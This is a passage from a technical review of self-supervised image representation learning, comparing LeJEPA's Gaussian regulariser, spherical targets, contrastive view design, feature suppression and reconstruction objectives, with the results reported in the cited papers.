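where $\mathrm{i}$ in the exponent is the imaginary unit. The average of the exponentials is the empirical characteristic function, a description of the projected numbers by frequency, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is its value for a standard normal distribution. The weight $w(t)$ keeps the integral finite. The published code evaluates it at 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5 and uses 256 slices by default.

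With the code's weight, $w(t) = e^{-t^2/2}$, a batch of 256 embeddings drawn from the target distribution gives an average $T$ of about 1.06. If the embeddings' projections onto a slice are all zero, $T$ is about 105.

Balestriero and LeCun considered simpler tests. Matching a few moments, such as variance and skewness, does not determine a distribution, and matching many makes the gradients unstable. Tests based on sorted values are harder to run across several processors. The Epps–Pulley test has bounded gradients, and the computation it needs grows linearly with batch size. In their experiments, 16 slices redrawn at every step worked better than thousands of fixed ones.

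LeJEPA adds SIGReg to a term that pulls the embedding of each view towards the average for its image. It needs no negatives, stop-gradient or second network. A large vision transformer trained this way reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier.

### The dispute over isotropy

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute both the method and the target. They first tested whether SIGReg can detect dimensional collapse. They confined batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions to a random subspace, then used gradient descent to adjust the embeddings within it to minimize SIGReg. For comparison, they drew 1,000 batches from an isotropic Gaussian and set the detection threshold at the 95th percentile of those batches' SIGReg scores.

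All the rank-48 batches passed SIGReg's test, with lower scores than any of the truly Gaussian batches. 90% of the rank-32 batches, which left half the dimensions empty, also passed. Using more slices did not help, but SIGReg rejected the rank-48 embeddings with batches of 1,024.

A random slice almost never points along an empty direction. It usually mixes empty and occupied directions, so the variance along it stays close to 1. If the embeddings occupy $r$ of $d$ dimensions evenly and have an average variance of 1 per dimension, the variance along a random slice has a standard deviation of

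$$\sqrt{\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}}$$

This is 0.10 for rank 48 in 64 dimensions. Even for Gaussian embeddings, the variance measured from 256 samples fluctuates by about $\sqrt{2/256} = 0.09$, so the collapse is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. With 1,024 samples, the fluctuation falls to 0.04. For a fixed ratio of $r$ to $d$, the signal weakens as the dimension grows. In 256 dimensions, Das and Chaudhari found that a batch could pass with 75% of its dimensions empty.

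These batches were easier to fit than real ones, because gradient descent could adjust every embedding separately, while an encoder has one set of weights for all images. Measurements of trained networks are therefore more informative. Das and Chaudhari trained an encoder with SIGReg on Tiny-ImageNet-200, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The variance of its 64-dimensional embeddings was spread over many dimensions, but not equally. Their participation ratio was 22.6 at epoch 40 and 40.0 at epoch 200, compared with 64 for a perfectly isotropic distribution.

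Kakati's reduced LeJEPA networks, by contrast, had nearly isotropic embeddings in 16 dimensions, which fits the finding that SIGReg works better in fewer dimensions. The networks' encoders still lost input information, so equal variances in the embeddings do not guarantee that an encoder keeps it.

#### Is the target right?

Das and Chaudhari object that the theory protects against the worst possible task. In the bird example, equal variances make species easier to predict and background harder. If most real tasks depend on properties that already vary strongly in the embeddings, unequal variances would be better on average. Das and Chaudhari cite earlier evidence that natural tasks do depend on such properties, but neither side has measured how often equal variances help or hurt on realistic tasks.

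They also argue that the Gaussian target conflicts with alignment. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. Suppose all views of image $i$ have embeddings of length $\rho_i$, and let $D_i$ measure how much their directions disagree. The alignment loss is then proportional to $\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$. If two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one must have length 7 and the other length 9, the sum is 27.7 when the image with more disagreement gets the shorter embedding and 37.3 when it gets the longer one. Alignment therefore favours shorter embeddings for ambiguous images, whose views disagree more. Since these images tend to lie between classes, length comes to depend on direction, which Das and Chaudhari observed in trained networks.

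An alternative, PolarReg, drops the independence requirement. It matches the distribution of embedding lengths to that of Gaussian vectors, and the distribution of inner products between the directions of different images to that of random directions. For both, it sorts the observed values and compares each with the value expected at its rank. This detects collapse better than SIGReg does, because vectors confined to fewer dimensions have larger inner products on average, however they are arranged. The PolarReg paper also uses embedding length to flag images from unfamiliar domains.

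On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they compared four losses with the same network and 100 epochs of training:

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% |
| Lengths, directions and independence | 79.98% |
| Lengths and directions only | 81.00% |
| PolarReg (lengths and directions, with a more stable update) | 82.42% |

Enforcing the Gaussian target more strictly improved accuracy by about one point, and dropping independence added another. These results support the objection to a full Gaussian, but not an objection to equal variances. Das and Chaudhari prove that if lengths and directions match PolarReg's targets exactly, every eigenvalue of the embeddings' second-moment matrix lies within $2/\sqrt{d}$ of 1. In 256 dimensions, that is between 0.875 and 1.125. PolarReg's target is therefore nearly isotropic, if isotropic means equal variance in every direction. The title's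 claim that features should not be isotropic is about the dependence between length and direction.

Das and Chaudhari found that LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet-100 varied by up to 7.7 points with its single trade-off parameter, although Balestriero and LeCun present this parameter as one that works across datasets. On the full ImageNet, a mid-sized transformer trained with PolarReg for 400 epochs reached 76.7% accuracy. In the same comparison, DINO reached 78.2% and iBOT, a related method that also masks patches, reached 79.8%. Neither DINO nor iBOT pushes its embeddings towards a Gaussian, so an explicit Gaussian target is not necessary for high accuracy.

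### Spheres and other targets

The best distribution also depends on which vectors the encoder may output. Kappiyath and colleagues show that several existing targets are the most spread-out distributions, in the sense of having the highest entropy, under different constraints:

| Constraint on the embeddings | Most spread-out distribution | Methods with this target |
|---|---|---|
| Mean zero, fixed total variance | Isotropic Gaussian | LeJEPA; VICReg matches its mean and covariance |
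| Fixed length | Uniform on the sphere | Contrastive methods |
| One of $K$ codes | Equal use of every code | SwAV, a clustering method |

Kappiyath and colleagues note that two losses with the same target are not necessarily equivalent. For example, many non-Gaussian distributions would satisfy VICReg's loss. Their own method, EBReg, trains a second network to estimate the direction in which the embeddings become denser, and pushes them the opposite way.

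*SPHERE-JEPA* (Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues, 2026) argues for the sphere on the same worst-case grounds that Balestriero and LeCun use for the Gaussian. Its nearest-neighbour predictor averages a fixed number of neighbours instead of all those within a fixed radius. In a Gaussian cloud, those neighbours tend to lie on the side nearer the centre, where points are denser, and in the sparse outer regions they can be far away. Nicollier and colleagues prove that the leading term of the worst-case bias grows without limit for any smooth density that covers the whole space, including the Gaussian. A uniform distribution on the sphere has no denser side, and it is optimal for this predictor, for linear prediction with a penalty, and for one kind of kernel method.

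The choice between a Gaussian and a sphere depends partly on a detail of the predictor. SPHERE-JEPA did about as well as LeJEPA on most standard benchmarks. It scored 1.8 points higher on ImageNet with a linear classifier, and more than six points higher in mean average precision on a texture-retrieval task designed to test nearest neighbours. The guarantee does not cover fine-tuning, which can change the geometry.

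A different argument starts from the properties that generate the inputs. Klindt and colleagues showed that if these properties follow a Gaussian distribution, and training aligns the views while matching the embeddings exactly to a Gaussian, the embeddings recover the properties up to a linear transformation. Among distributions on ordinary flat space, only the Gaussian has this guarantee. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to curved spaces. For example, if the underlying property is a viewing direction, which is a point on a sphere, training with a spherical target recovers it up to rotation or reflection.

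In the simulations, recovery was usually better when the target matched the underlying geometry, and a mismatched target distorted that geometry. The possible pairs of angles for a two-joint robot arm form a torus, so neither a spherical nor a Gaussian target matched.

This is a stronger result than avoiding collapse, because recovery up to rotation or reflection preserves every distance between the underlying properties. But it assumes that the correct distribution is known, that the embeddings match it exactly, and that the two views differ by a small random step in the underlying properties, where no property tends to change more than the others. SimCLR's colour distortion violates the last assumption, since it can change the tint of a bird photograph greatly while leaving the species the same.

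## What joint-embedding objectives keep and drop

When SimCLR recolours a bird photograph, the new view shows the same bird and background in a different tint. Joint-embedding training compares such views, so what the encoder learns depends on what they have in common. This matters for the first two steps of the argument for pretraining without labels, which assume that a label-free objective does not reward the encoder for dropping information irrelevant to the label, and that the features therefore keep that information.

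### Shared and view-specific information

Suppose the bird photographs come in 64 species, 256 backgrounds and 8 tints, all independent and equally likely. Each photograph then contains 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 bits of information. If augmentation gives every view a new random tint, two views of one photograph share the 14 bits for species and background. The 3 bits for tint are view-specific, because one view's tint reveals nothing about the other's. The number of bits that one view reveals about another is their mutual information, $I(v_1; v_2)$, which is 14 here.

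An embedding that includes tint differs between two views of the same photograph, and the loss penalises that difference. In the earlier example, where augmentation adds noise of variance 5 to the tint of each view, a coordinate that copies tint adds 10 to the average squared distance between the two embeddings. The network can lower this part of the loss by ignoring tint. The loss doesn't use labels, so this is true whether the user later wants to identify species or spot a faulty camera.

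Training rewards information shared between views only to the extent that it helps tell photographs apart. If the network can already use the background to find the matching view, learning the species barely lowers the loss.

*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses two definitions for what an encoder keeps. An encoder $f$ is *sufficient* if its output $f(v_1)$ contains as much information about the other view $v_2$ as its input $v_1$ does, so that $I(f(v_1); v_2) = I(v_1; v_2)$. A sufficient encoder is *minimal sufficient* if no other sufficient encoder keeps less information about its input. For the bird photographs, an encoder that keeps only species and background is minimal sufficient, while one that also keeps tint is sufficient but not minimal.

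### Choosing views for a known task

Tian and colleagues argue that good views share everything the later task needs and as little else as possible, which they call the InfoMin principle. If $x$ is the image and $y$ the label, the best views minimise $I(v_1; v_2)$ subject to

$$I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

For identifying species, augmentation should therefore replace the background as well as the tint, so that the views share only 6 bits. The encoder misses relevant information if the views share less than the task needs, but if they share more, it keeps irrelevant information that can make a classifier generalise worse.

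To test this, Tian and colleagues used pairs of 64-pixel patches from the same image as views and moved the patches further apart to reduce the information they shared. As the offset grew, accuracy on two other datasets rose, peaked at 128 pixels, and then fell. Varying the strength of cropping or colour distortion on ImageNet produced similar peaks. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) also reports that classification was best when the views shared an intermediate amount of information. With stronger augmentations based on the principle, Tian and colleagues reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

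This works well for classification but poorly for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If the views are ideal for identifying species, a minimal sufficient encoder keeps only the species, as the classifier's encoder did in the earlier example. Researchers also tend to choose augmentations that improve classification, so knowledge of the labels can influence the features even if the loss never uses a label. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) notes that choosing augmentations by hand is arguably a form of weak supervision.

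### What a minimal representation leaves out

InfoMin assumes that the task is known in advance. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, consider what happens when it is not. Let $T$ be the information a later task requires and $z_{\min}$ a minimal sufficient representation of $v_1$. They prove that

$$I(v_1; T) = I(z_{\min}; T) + I(v_1; T \mid v_2)$$

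The last term is the information about the task that $v_1$ contains but $v_2$ does not. If the task is to identify the tint of $v_1$, the equation becomes 3 = 0 + 3, so the representation is useless for the task. If the task is to identify the species, the equation becomes 6 = 6 + 0, so the representation keeps all the information $v_1$ contains about the species.

The theorem applies to minimal representations, and Wang and colleagues have only indirect evidence that trained encoders are close to minimal. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and added penalties meant to remove view-specific information. Accuracy barely changed, which they interpret as a sign that little of this information remained. But the penalties may have had little effect, because they measure the distance between the two views' vectors, which SimCLR's loss already reduces. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy on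 other datasets fell with longer training, as it would if the encoder gradually lost view-specific information.

They then added a decoder that reconstructs each view from its representation, so that the loss rewards view-specific information too. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on the frozen encoder:

| Pretraining data | Test data | SimCLR | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
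| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 29.5% | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 42.8% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 59.9% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet | Flowers | 93.5% | 94.5% |

Reconstruction helps mainly on datasets other than the pretraining dataset, where the views are less likely to share everything the task needs. But the gains may not come entirely from view-specific information. A version that has no decoder and instead pushes the representations of different images apart raised accuracy on flowers by about as much, and pushing images apart can also strengthen shared information.

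Wang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with labels. These networks beat plain SimCLR on five of the six other datasets, including flowers, where they scored 46.1% against SimCLR's 42.8%. Training without labels did not produce more transferable features in this experiment, but results can differ at larger scale. After pretraining on ImageNet, Tian and colleagues' contrastive network reached an average precision of 57.6 in one object-detection test, compared with 53.5 for a supervised network. However, they fine-tuned both networks on labelled data, so this comparison does not show what the frozen features contained.

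### Separating content from style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues divide the properties of an image into *content*, which augmentation never changes, and *style*, which it may change. They prove that training can recover the content completely and remove the style. In their most realistic version of the theorem, the encoder $g$ outputs $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1, where $n_c$ is the number of content properties, and minimises

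$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

Here $\tilde x$ is an augmented copy of $x$, and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out the outputs are. If an output depended on style, it would sometimes differ between the two views, which would increase the left term. Entropy is highest when the outputs fill the available space evenly. With only $n_c$ content properties, a smooth encoder needs all of them to do that. The output at the minimum is therefore an invertible function of the content.

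The theorem assumes that a smooth, invertible process turns the properties into an image, that augmentation leaves content exactly unchanged, and that every style property has some chance of varying over a continuous range. It also assumes the number of content properties is known. Von Kügelgen and colleagues connect the result to SimCLR because SimCLR's InfoNCE loss, with many negatives, also rewards both alignment and spread-out embeddings.

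In simulations with five content and five style properties, a nonlinear predictor recovered 98% to 100% of the variance in content from the encoder's output. It recovered 7% of the variance in style when the properties were all independent, but 80% when style depended on content.

That 80% is possible even if the encoder does not respond to style. For example, if photographs of forest birds tend to be greenish, features that encode only species still allow a good guess at the tint. But a forest bird in a magenta photograph would get the same features as any other bird of its species. Accurate predictions of a property on ordinary data therefore do not show that the features would change if the property took an unusual value.

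### Feature suppression

In that theorem, the encoder loses no shared information. Real encoders often do, because one shared property can prevent the network from learning another. This is called feature suppression. Tian and colleagues demonstrated it with videos of a handwritten digit moving over a background photograph. They controlled whether the second view had the same digit, background or digit position as the first, then tested how well the frozen encoder supported three tasks:

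| What the views share | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

When the views shared only the digit, the encoder learned the digit and little about the background. But when they shared all three properties, it learned the background, and its digit error was close to the roughly 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. Kakati's encoders also lost information that both views shared, but they had learned it first.

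#### How few bits are enough

The InfoNCE loss $\ell$ with $K$ candidates satisfies

$$I(v_1; v_2) \ge \log K - \ell$$

Since $\ell$ cannot be negative, the right-hand side cannot exceed $\log K$. For SimCLR's default of 8,191 candidates, this limit is 13 bits. Once the network has learned enough shared information to pick the right candidate nearly every time, learning more barely lowers the loss.

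Suppose there are 32 equally likely backgrounds, and the network recognises only the background. About 256 of the 8,190 negatives have the same background as the positive, so the lowest possible loss is about 5.5, compared with 9.0 for random guessing. Learning the species as well would still lower the loss a lot. With 32,768 backgrounds, an average of only 0.25 negatives match, and recognising the background alone can reduce the loss to about 0.16. Learning the species can then lower the loss by at most another 0.16, however useful the species may be later.

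In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) attached a random number to each image as extra channels. Augmentation changed the image but left the number the same in both views. On CIFAR-10, a number of fewer than 15 bits was enough to make the network ignore the image completely. Other contrastive losses and larger batches did not prevent this, and BYOL, which has no negatives, had the same problem in a preliminary test. Each additional bit requires roughly twice the batch size, so 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch.

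In another experiment, they placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other up to 80 pixels. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier identified the small digit from the frozen features:

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
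| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scored about 17%, so at the higher temperature SimCLR eventually learned almost nothing about the small digit. The supervised network kept information about the digit throughout. Lowering the temperature delayed the suppression but did not prevent it.

A crowded image does not always cause suppression. SimCLR's accuracy stayed around 99% with up to eight digits on the canvas when they were all the same size. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their images are not fully realistic, so the exact thresholds may not apply to ordinary photographs.

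#### Can better optimisation prevent it?

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that an encoder can suppress a feature and still reach the lowest possible loss. They assume that an image has several independent features, each distributed uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere. For example, if these features include the background and the species shown, an encoder that outputs only one of them gives both views of an image the same embedding and spreads the embeddings uniformly over the embedding sphere. With unlimited negatives, this is enough to minimize the loss.

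Robinson and colleagues' result is consistent with von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the output has exactly as many dimensions as the content, so the encoder needs all of the content to fill the output space. In Robinson and colleagues' setting, one feature is enough to fill it. Real images match neither case exactly, but the comparison shows that even perfect alignment and uniformity don't guarantee that an encoder keeps everything the views share.

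Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 SimCLR encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at predicting colour but worse at predicting shape and texture. Lowering the temperature improved prediction of shape and texture but worsened prediction of colour. A low temperature gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the image. If those negatives have the same colour as the image, the network has to use something other than colour to distinguish them from it.

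#### Embedding size and simplicity bias

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied which of several equally good solutions training is likely to find. They used a linear network and a contrastive loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE. When the embedding has too few dimensions for all the features, some solutions with the lowest loss keep the feature that defines the class. But the one with the smallest weights keeps the features with the largest variance until it runs out of dimensions, so it drops the class feature if that feature varies too little. They expect gradient descent to do the same because it is known to favour simple solutions, and their simulations of the linear network agree.

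A larger embedding should then help. On CIFAR-100 images with one added random bit, Xue and colleagues increased the network's width setting from 4 to 128, and accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 11.7% to 38.5%. But widening the network increases its overall capacity as well as its embedding size, so the gain may not come entirely from reduced suppression.

They also prove that a larger embedding does not always reduce suppression. Suppose each image has its own distinctive irrelevant feature, and augmentation leaves that feature intact but slightly perturbs the class feature. The solution with the smallest weights then drops the class feature, however large the embedding is. In their experiments with handwritten digits, a larger embedding usually reduced suppression, but not when the images had 15 random bits.

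### Measuring what the features contain

To test what an encoder keeps, researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to predict a property from the frozen features. Von Kügelgen and colleagues did this with rendered images of seven kinds of object. They trained encoders with InfoNCE and different augmentations, then probed the eight-number output on which they had computed the loss. The table shows accuracy for object class and the share of variance explained for the other properties:

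| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

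Colour distortion removes nearly all information about background hue from the features, as expected, since it changes hue. When small crops are the only augmentation, the features keep only background hue. Class accuracy is then at chance (one in seven), even though cropping does not change the object's class. Adding colour distortion makes hue useless for matching views, so the encoder learns class, position and rotation instead. Adding an augmentation can therefore make an encoder keep more properties, even though it removes one.

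It is not always easy to predict how altering the training images will affect what an encoder keeps. Cropping moves an object within the image, yet an encoder trained with small crops and colour distortion still kept much of the information about position. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it can be difficult to design image alterations that leave specific properties unchanged.

#### Representations keep more than embeddings

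These probes used the embedding, which is the output used to compute the loss, whereas later tasks usually use the representation before the projector. The original SimCLR paper compared the two after adding random quarter-turns to the augmentations. A small network predicted the rotation with 67.6% accuracy from the representation but only 25.6% from the embedding, where guessing gives 25%. When the augmentations added noise to some images instead, the network identified those images with 99.5% accuracy from the representation and 59.6% from the embedding, where guessing gives 50%.

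The loss thus removed almost all information about rotation from the embedding but left much of it in the representation. This is the best evidence here that pretrained features keep more than the objective rewards. But the loss did not reward keeping rotation information in the representation either, so other encoders may not keep it.

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) argues that the outputs that minimise DINO's loss do not change with colour, contrast or style. The proof requires all views of an image to have the same output, so the same reasoning would also rule out sensitivity to layout. The result applies to the output on which DINO computes its loss, and only when that loss is at its minimum.

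*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) trained a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, to reconstruct images from DINO's 2,048-dimensional representations. The results were very close to the original photographs, so the representation must retain much more than object class. But the diffusion model has also learned what photographs usually look like and can fill in plausible details missing from the representation. A detail is good evidence of what the representation retains only if it matches the original and recurs across several images generated from the same representation.

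#### Recent encoders

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are larger successors to DINO, trained without labels on much larger image collections. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) measured how similar an image's features were before and after rotation, using DINOv2 and encoders from outside the DINO family. Similarity fell as the angle increased for every encoder, and fell fastest for DINOv2, so DINOv2's features respond to orientation. The test doesn't show whether a probe could recover the angle. Similarity scores are also hard to compare across encoders, because a large feature component common to all images keeps the score high.

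*What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2's features for individual image patches. Researchers altered an image, computed its patch features, moved the features back to their original positions, and applied a linear probe that labels the object in each patch. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.76 both for unaltered images and for images shifted sideways with wraparound. It fell to 0.46 after a quarter-turn and 0.48 when they turned the image upside down. Orientation changes the features the probe relies on, which may be because the features encode orientation or because DINOv2 is worse at recognising objects that are not upright.

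The information an encoder keeps can also depend on the layer. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested a supervised network, CLIP (which learns from images and captions), DINOv2 and DINOv3. All four retained information about text in their earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 retained it in their final layers. In a harder test with drawings of three-dimensional block figures, only the deepest layers of one large DINOv3 model had enough information to tell the figures apart. An uncertainty method that uses only DINOv2's final layer could therefore miss differences that an earlier layer contains.

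DINOv3 adds a loss term to stabilise its patch features during large-scale training. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that these features perform very well on tasks such as estimating depth and matching points across images, which require geometric information as well as object class.

### Keeping what the objective would drop

Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification to counter suppression by making the network rely on more than its easiest shared feature. The method shifts the embeddings of the positive and the negatives by a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the directions that most increase the loss. This lowers the similarity to the positive by $\varepsilon$ and raises the similarity to each negative by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a temperature of 0.1, the positive's weight relative to each negative in the loss shrinks by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so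 a feature that was barely enough to identify the positive is no longer enough. Robinson and colleagues add this harder loss to the ordinary one and report less suppression and better results on photographs and medical images. The method cannot preserve tint if augmentation changes it randomly, because the embeddings of the two views still have to match.

Labels can also help. Xue and colleagues combined contrastive losses with and without labels, which raised accuracy on handwritten digits with added random bits from 61.2% to 79.4%. But the labels directly reward only features that help predict them, so this method doesn't ensure that the features keep an unlabelled property such as tint.

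The simplest way to keep a property that an augmentation changes is to leave out that augmentation. Without colour distortion, for example, the two views of an image share its tint. But this can make the encoder lose many other properties. On the rendered images, an encoder trained with small crops alone kept background hue and lost everything else that von Kügelgen and colleagues measured.

Wang and colleagues used reconstruction, which leaves the augmentations in place but requires a decoder and a weight for the added loss. They found that accuracy rises and then falls as this weight increases, probably because the representation starts to include noise. Later tasks can also need more labelled data because of the added information.

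Equivariant objectives use augmentation to preserve information instead of removing it. An encoder is equivariant if altering the input changes its representation in a predictable way:

$$f(t(x)) = M_t\, f(x)$$

Here $t$ is the alteration, such as a change of tint, and $M_t$ is a transformation that depends on $t$ but not on the image. If $M_t$ is always the identity, the representation ignores the alteration, which is what ordinary joint-embedding training encourages. An equivariant objective has to reward changes in the representation that reflect the alteration.

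A simple way to make representations keep information that augmentations change is to train a small network to predict, from the representations of two views, how their augmentations differed. Suppose a photograph has tint $c$ and its views have tints $c + a$ and $c + a'$, where $a$ and $a'$ are independent with mean zero and variance 5. If the representations contain no information about tint, the best prediction of $a - a'$ is zero, with an average squared error of 10. If they contain each view's tint, subtracting one from the other gives the exact answer, so the loss is lower when the representations keep tint.

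The two losses conflict because the joint-embedding loss rewards agreement between the views, while the added loss rewards information about how they differ. Separate output networks for the two losses reduce the conflict, but someone still has to choose how to weight them. Keeping tint also uses capacity for information that a species classifier might not need. And the added loss protects only properties that the augmentations vary in a known way, so it would not stop background features from suppressing species features.

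Nor does it require tint to have much effect on distance, because the small network can scale up even a tiny difference.

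## How reconstruction objectives differ in what they keep

A reconstruction objective compares the network's output with the input, so discarding a photograph's tint raises the loss. In JEPA training, by contrast, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and target. *Predictive Closure* (2026) points out that the JEPA objective therefore does not specify what the representation should contain, beyond what the anti-collapse term requires.

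Perfect reconstruction requires the representation to contain everything in the input. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 numbers, so an encoder that outputs 2,048 numbers usually has to leave something out. Reconstruction training then keeps whatever reduces the pixel error most, which may not be what a later task needs.

### The linear autoencoder

In a linear autoencoder, the encoder is a matrix $A$ that turns the input $x$ into $k$ numbers, and the decoder is a matrix $B$ that turns them back. Training minimises

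$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - BAx\|^2$$

For inputs with mean zero, the best encoder keeps the $k$ directions of greatest variance. This is principal component analysis (PCA), and the remaining error is the total variance of the dropped directions.

The bird photographs have variance 1 in species, 4 in background and 2 in tint. If the encoder may output two numbers, it has three simple options:

| Properties kept | Reconstruction error |
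|---|---|
| Background and tint | 1 |
| Species and background | 2 |
| Species and tint | 4 |

The autoencoder therefore keeps background and tint and drops species, which varies least between photographs. A joint-embedding encoder trained with strong recolouring keeps species and background and drops tint, because the augmentation changes it. Neither encoder uses labels in training.

A background value of 10 would change the vector this autoencoder produces. But a photograph with a species value of 10 and an average background and tint would get the same vector as the average photograph.

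### High variance and useful information

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested how well variance matches usefulness in real photographs. They computed the eigenvectors of the pixel covariance matrix, projected every training and test image onto either the high-variance or the low-variance eigenvectors, and trained a small ResNet to classify the filtered images.

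On Tiny ImageNet, the network reached 45% accuracy with the directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with low-variance directions that explain only 20%. The two sets of directions overlap, since these shares add up to 110%, so the low-variance images still contained some of the same information as the high-variance images. The high-variance directions are less informative about object class, but 45% is far above chance with 200 classes, so "uninformative" is too strong a description of them.

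The mismatch between reconstruction and classification depends on the dataset. For pictures without a background, Balestriero and LeCun found that the two tasks need much the same directions, even when the encoder's output is only 20% as wide as the input. Backgrounds, higher resolution and finer classes increase the mismatch. On Tiny ImageNet, their measure of agreement between the two tasks rose only in proportion to the number of directions kept, so full agreement required keeping all of them.

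#### What autoencoders learn last

Autoencoders also learn the low-variance directions last. Balestriero and LeCun tracked the reconstruction error along each eigenvector during training and saw the high-variance directions improve first, in both convolutional and fully connected networks. Formulas that Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) derived in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* explain this order. In a deep linear autoencoder that starts from small weights, the time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its variance. Species would take about four times as long to learn as background. In natural images the variances fall off exponentially, so the last directions take exponentially longer.

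Someone who stops training when the reconstructions look good may therefore stop before the encoder has learned the details that distinguish similar objects.

#### Equal loss, different features

Autoencoders with the same reconstruction error can learn features that differ widely in usefulness. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes. One network in each pair was trained only to reconstruct images, while the other also had a classifier attached to its representation during training. The two could reach the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, but classification accuracy at a given error ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

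Low-variance directions contribute little to the reconstruction error. An encoder with enough capacity can include them while giving up almost nothing else, but including them barely reduces the loss.

The evidence so far concerns classification, which Balestriero and LeCun call perception. An encoder that uses its capacity to represent the background is better suited to detecting a photograph with an odd background than one that recognises species.

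### The two objectives in closed form

Autoencoders can also be trained on augmented views, so a fair comparison has to use the same augmentation for both objectives. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues solved this case exactly for linear networks in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025). Their reconstruction network is trained to recover the original input from an augmented view. Their joint-embedding network minimises the squared distance between the outputs for two views, under the constraint that each output dimension has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others.

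Suppose the properties of a photograph are independent. Let $s$ be a property's variance between photographs, and let $a$ be the variance of the noise that augmentation adds to it. The solutions then amount to giving each property a score and keeping the $k$ properties with the highest scores:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{s^2}{s+a} \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{s}{s+a}$$

The reconstruction score is how much keeping the property reduces the network's squared error. The joint-embedding score is the property's correlation between two views. Expressing tint in units ten times smaller would multiply its reconstruction score by 100 and leave its joint-embedding score unchanged.

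For the bird photographs, let augmentation change only the tint. Species then scores 1 under both objectives, and background scores 4 for reconstruction and 1 for joint embedding. The table shows what a two-number encoder keeps:

| Noise added to tint | Tint's reconstruction score | Tint's joint-embedding score | Reconstruction keeps | Joint embedding keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Background and tint | Any two (all tie) |
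| 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | Background and tint | Species and background |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | Species and background | Species and background |

Joint embedding drops tint if augmentation changes it at all, while reconstruction drops it only when the added variance exceeds 2. With noise of 5, both encoders keep the same properties. A reconstruction loss therefore does not guarantee that an encoder keeps the properties that augmentation changes.

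The constraint gives every joint-embedding output the same variance, whereas the reconstruction loss does not fix the scale, because a decoder can undo any invertible linear change to the representation. For example, an autoencoder could shrink the features that encode the background to one hundredth of their size and reconstruct the background just as well.

#### How well augmentation has to match the noise

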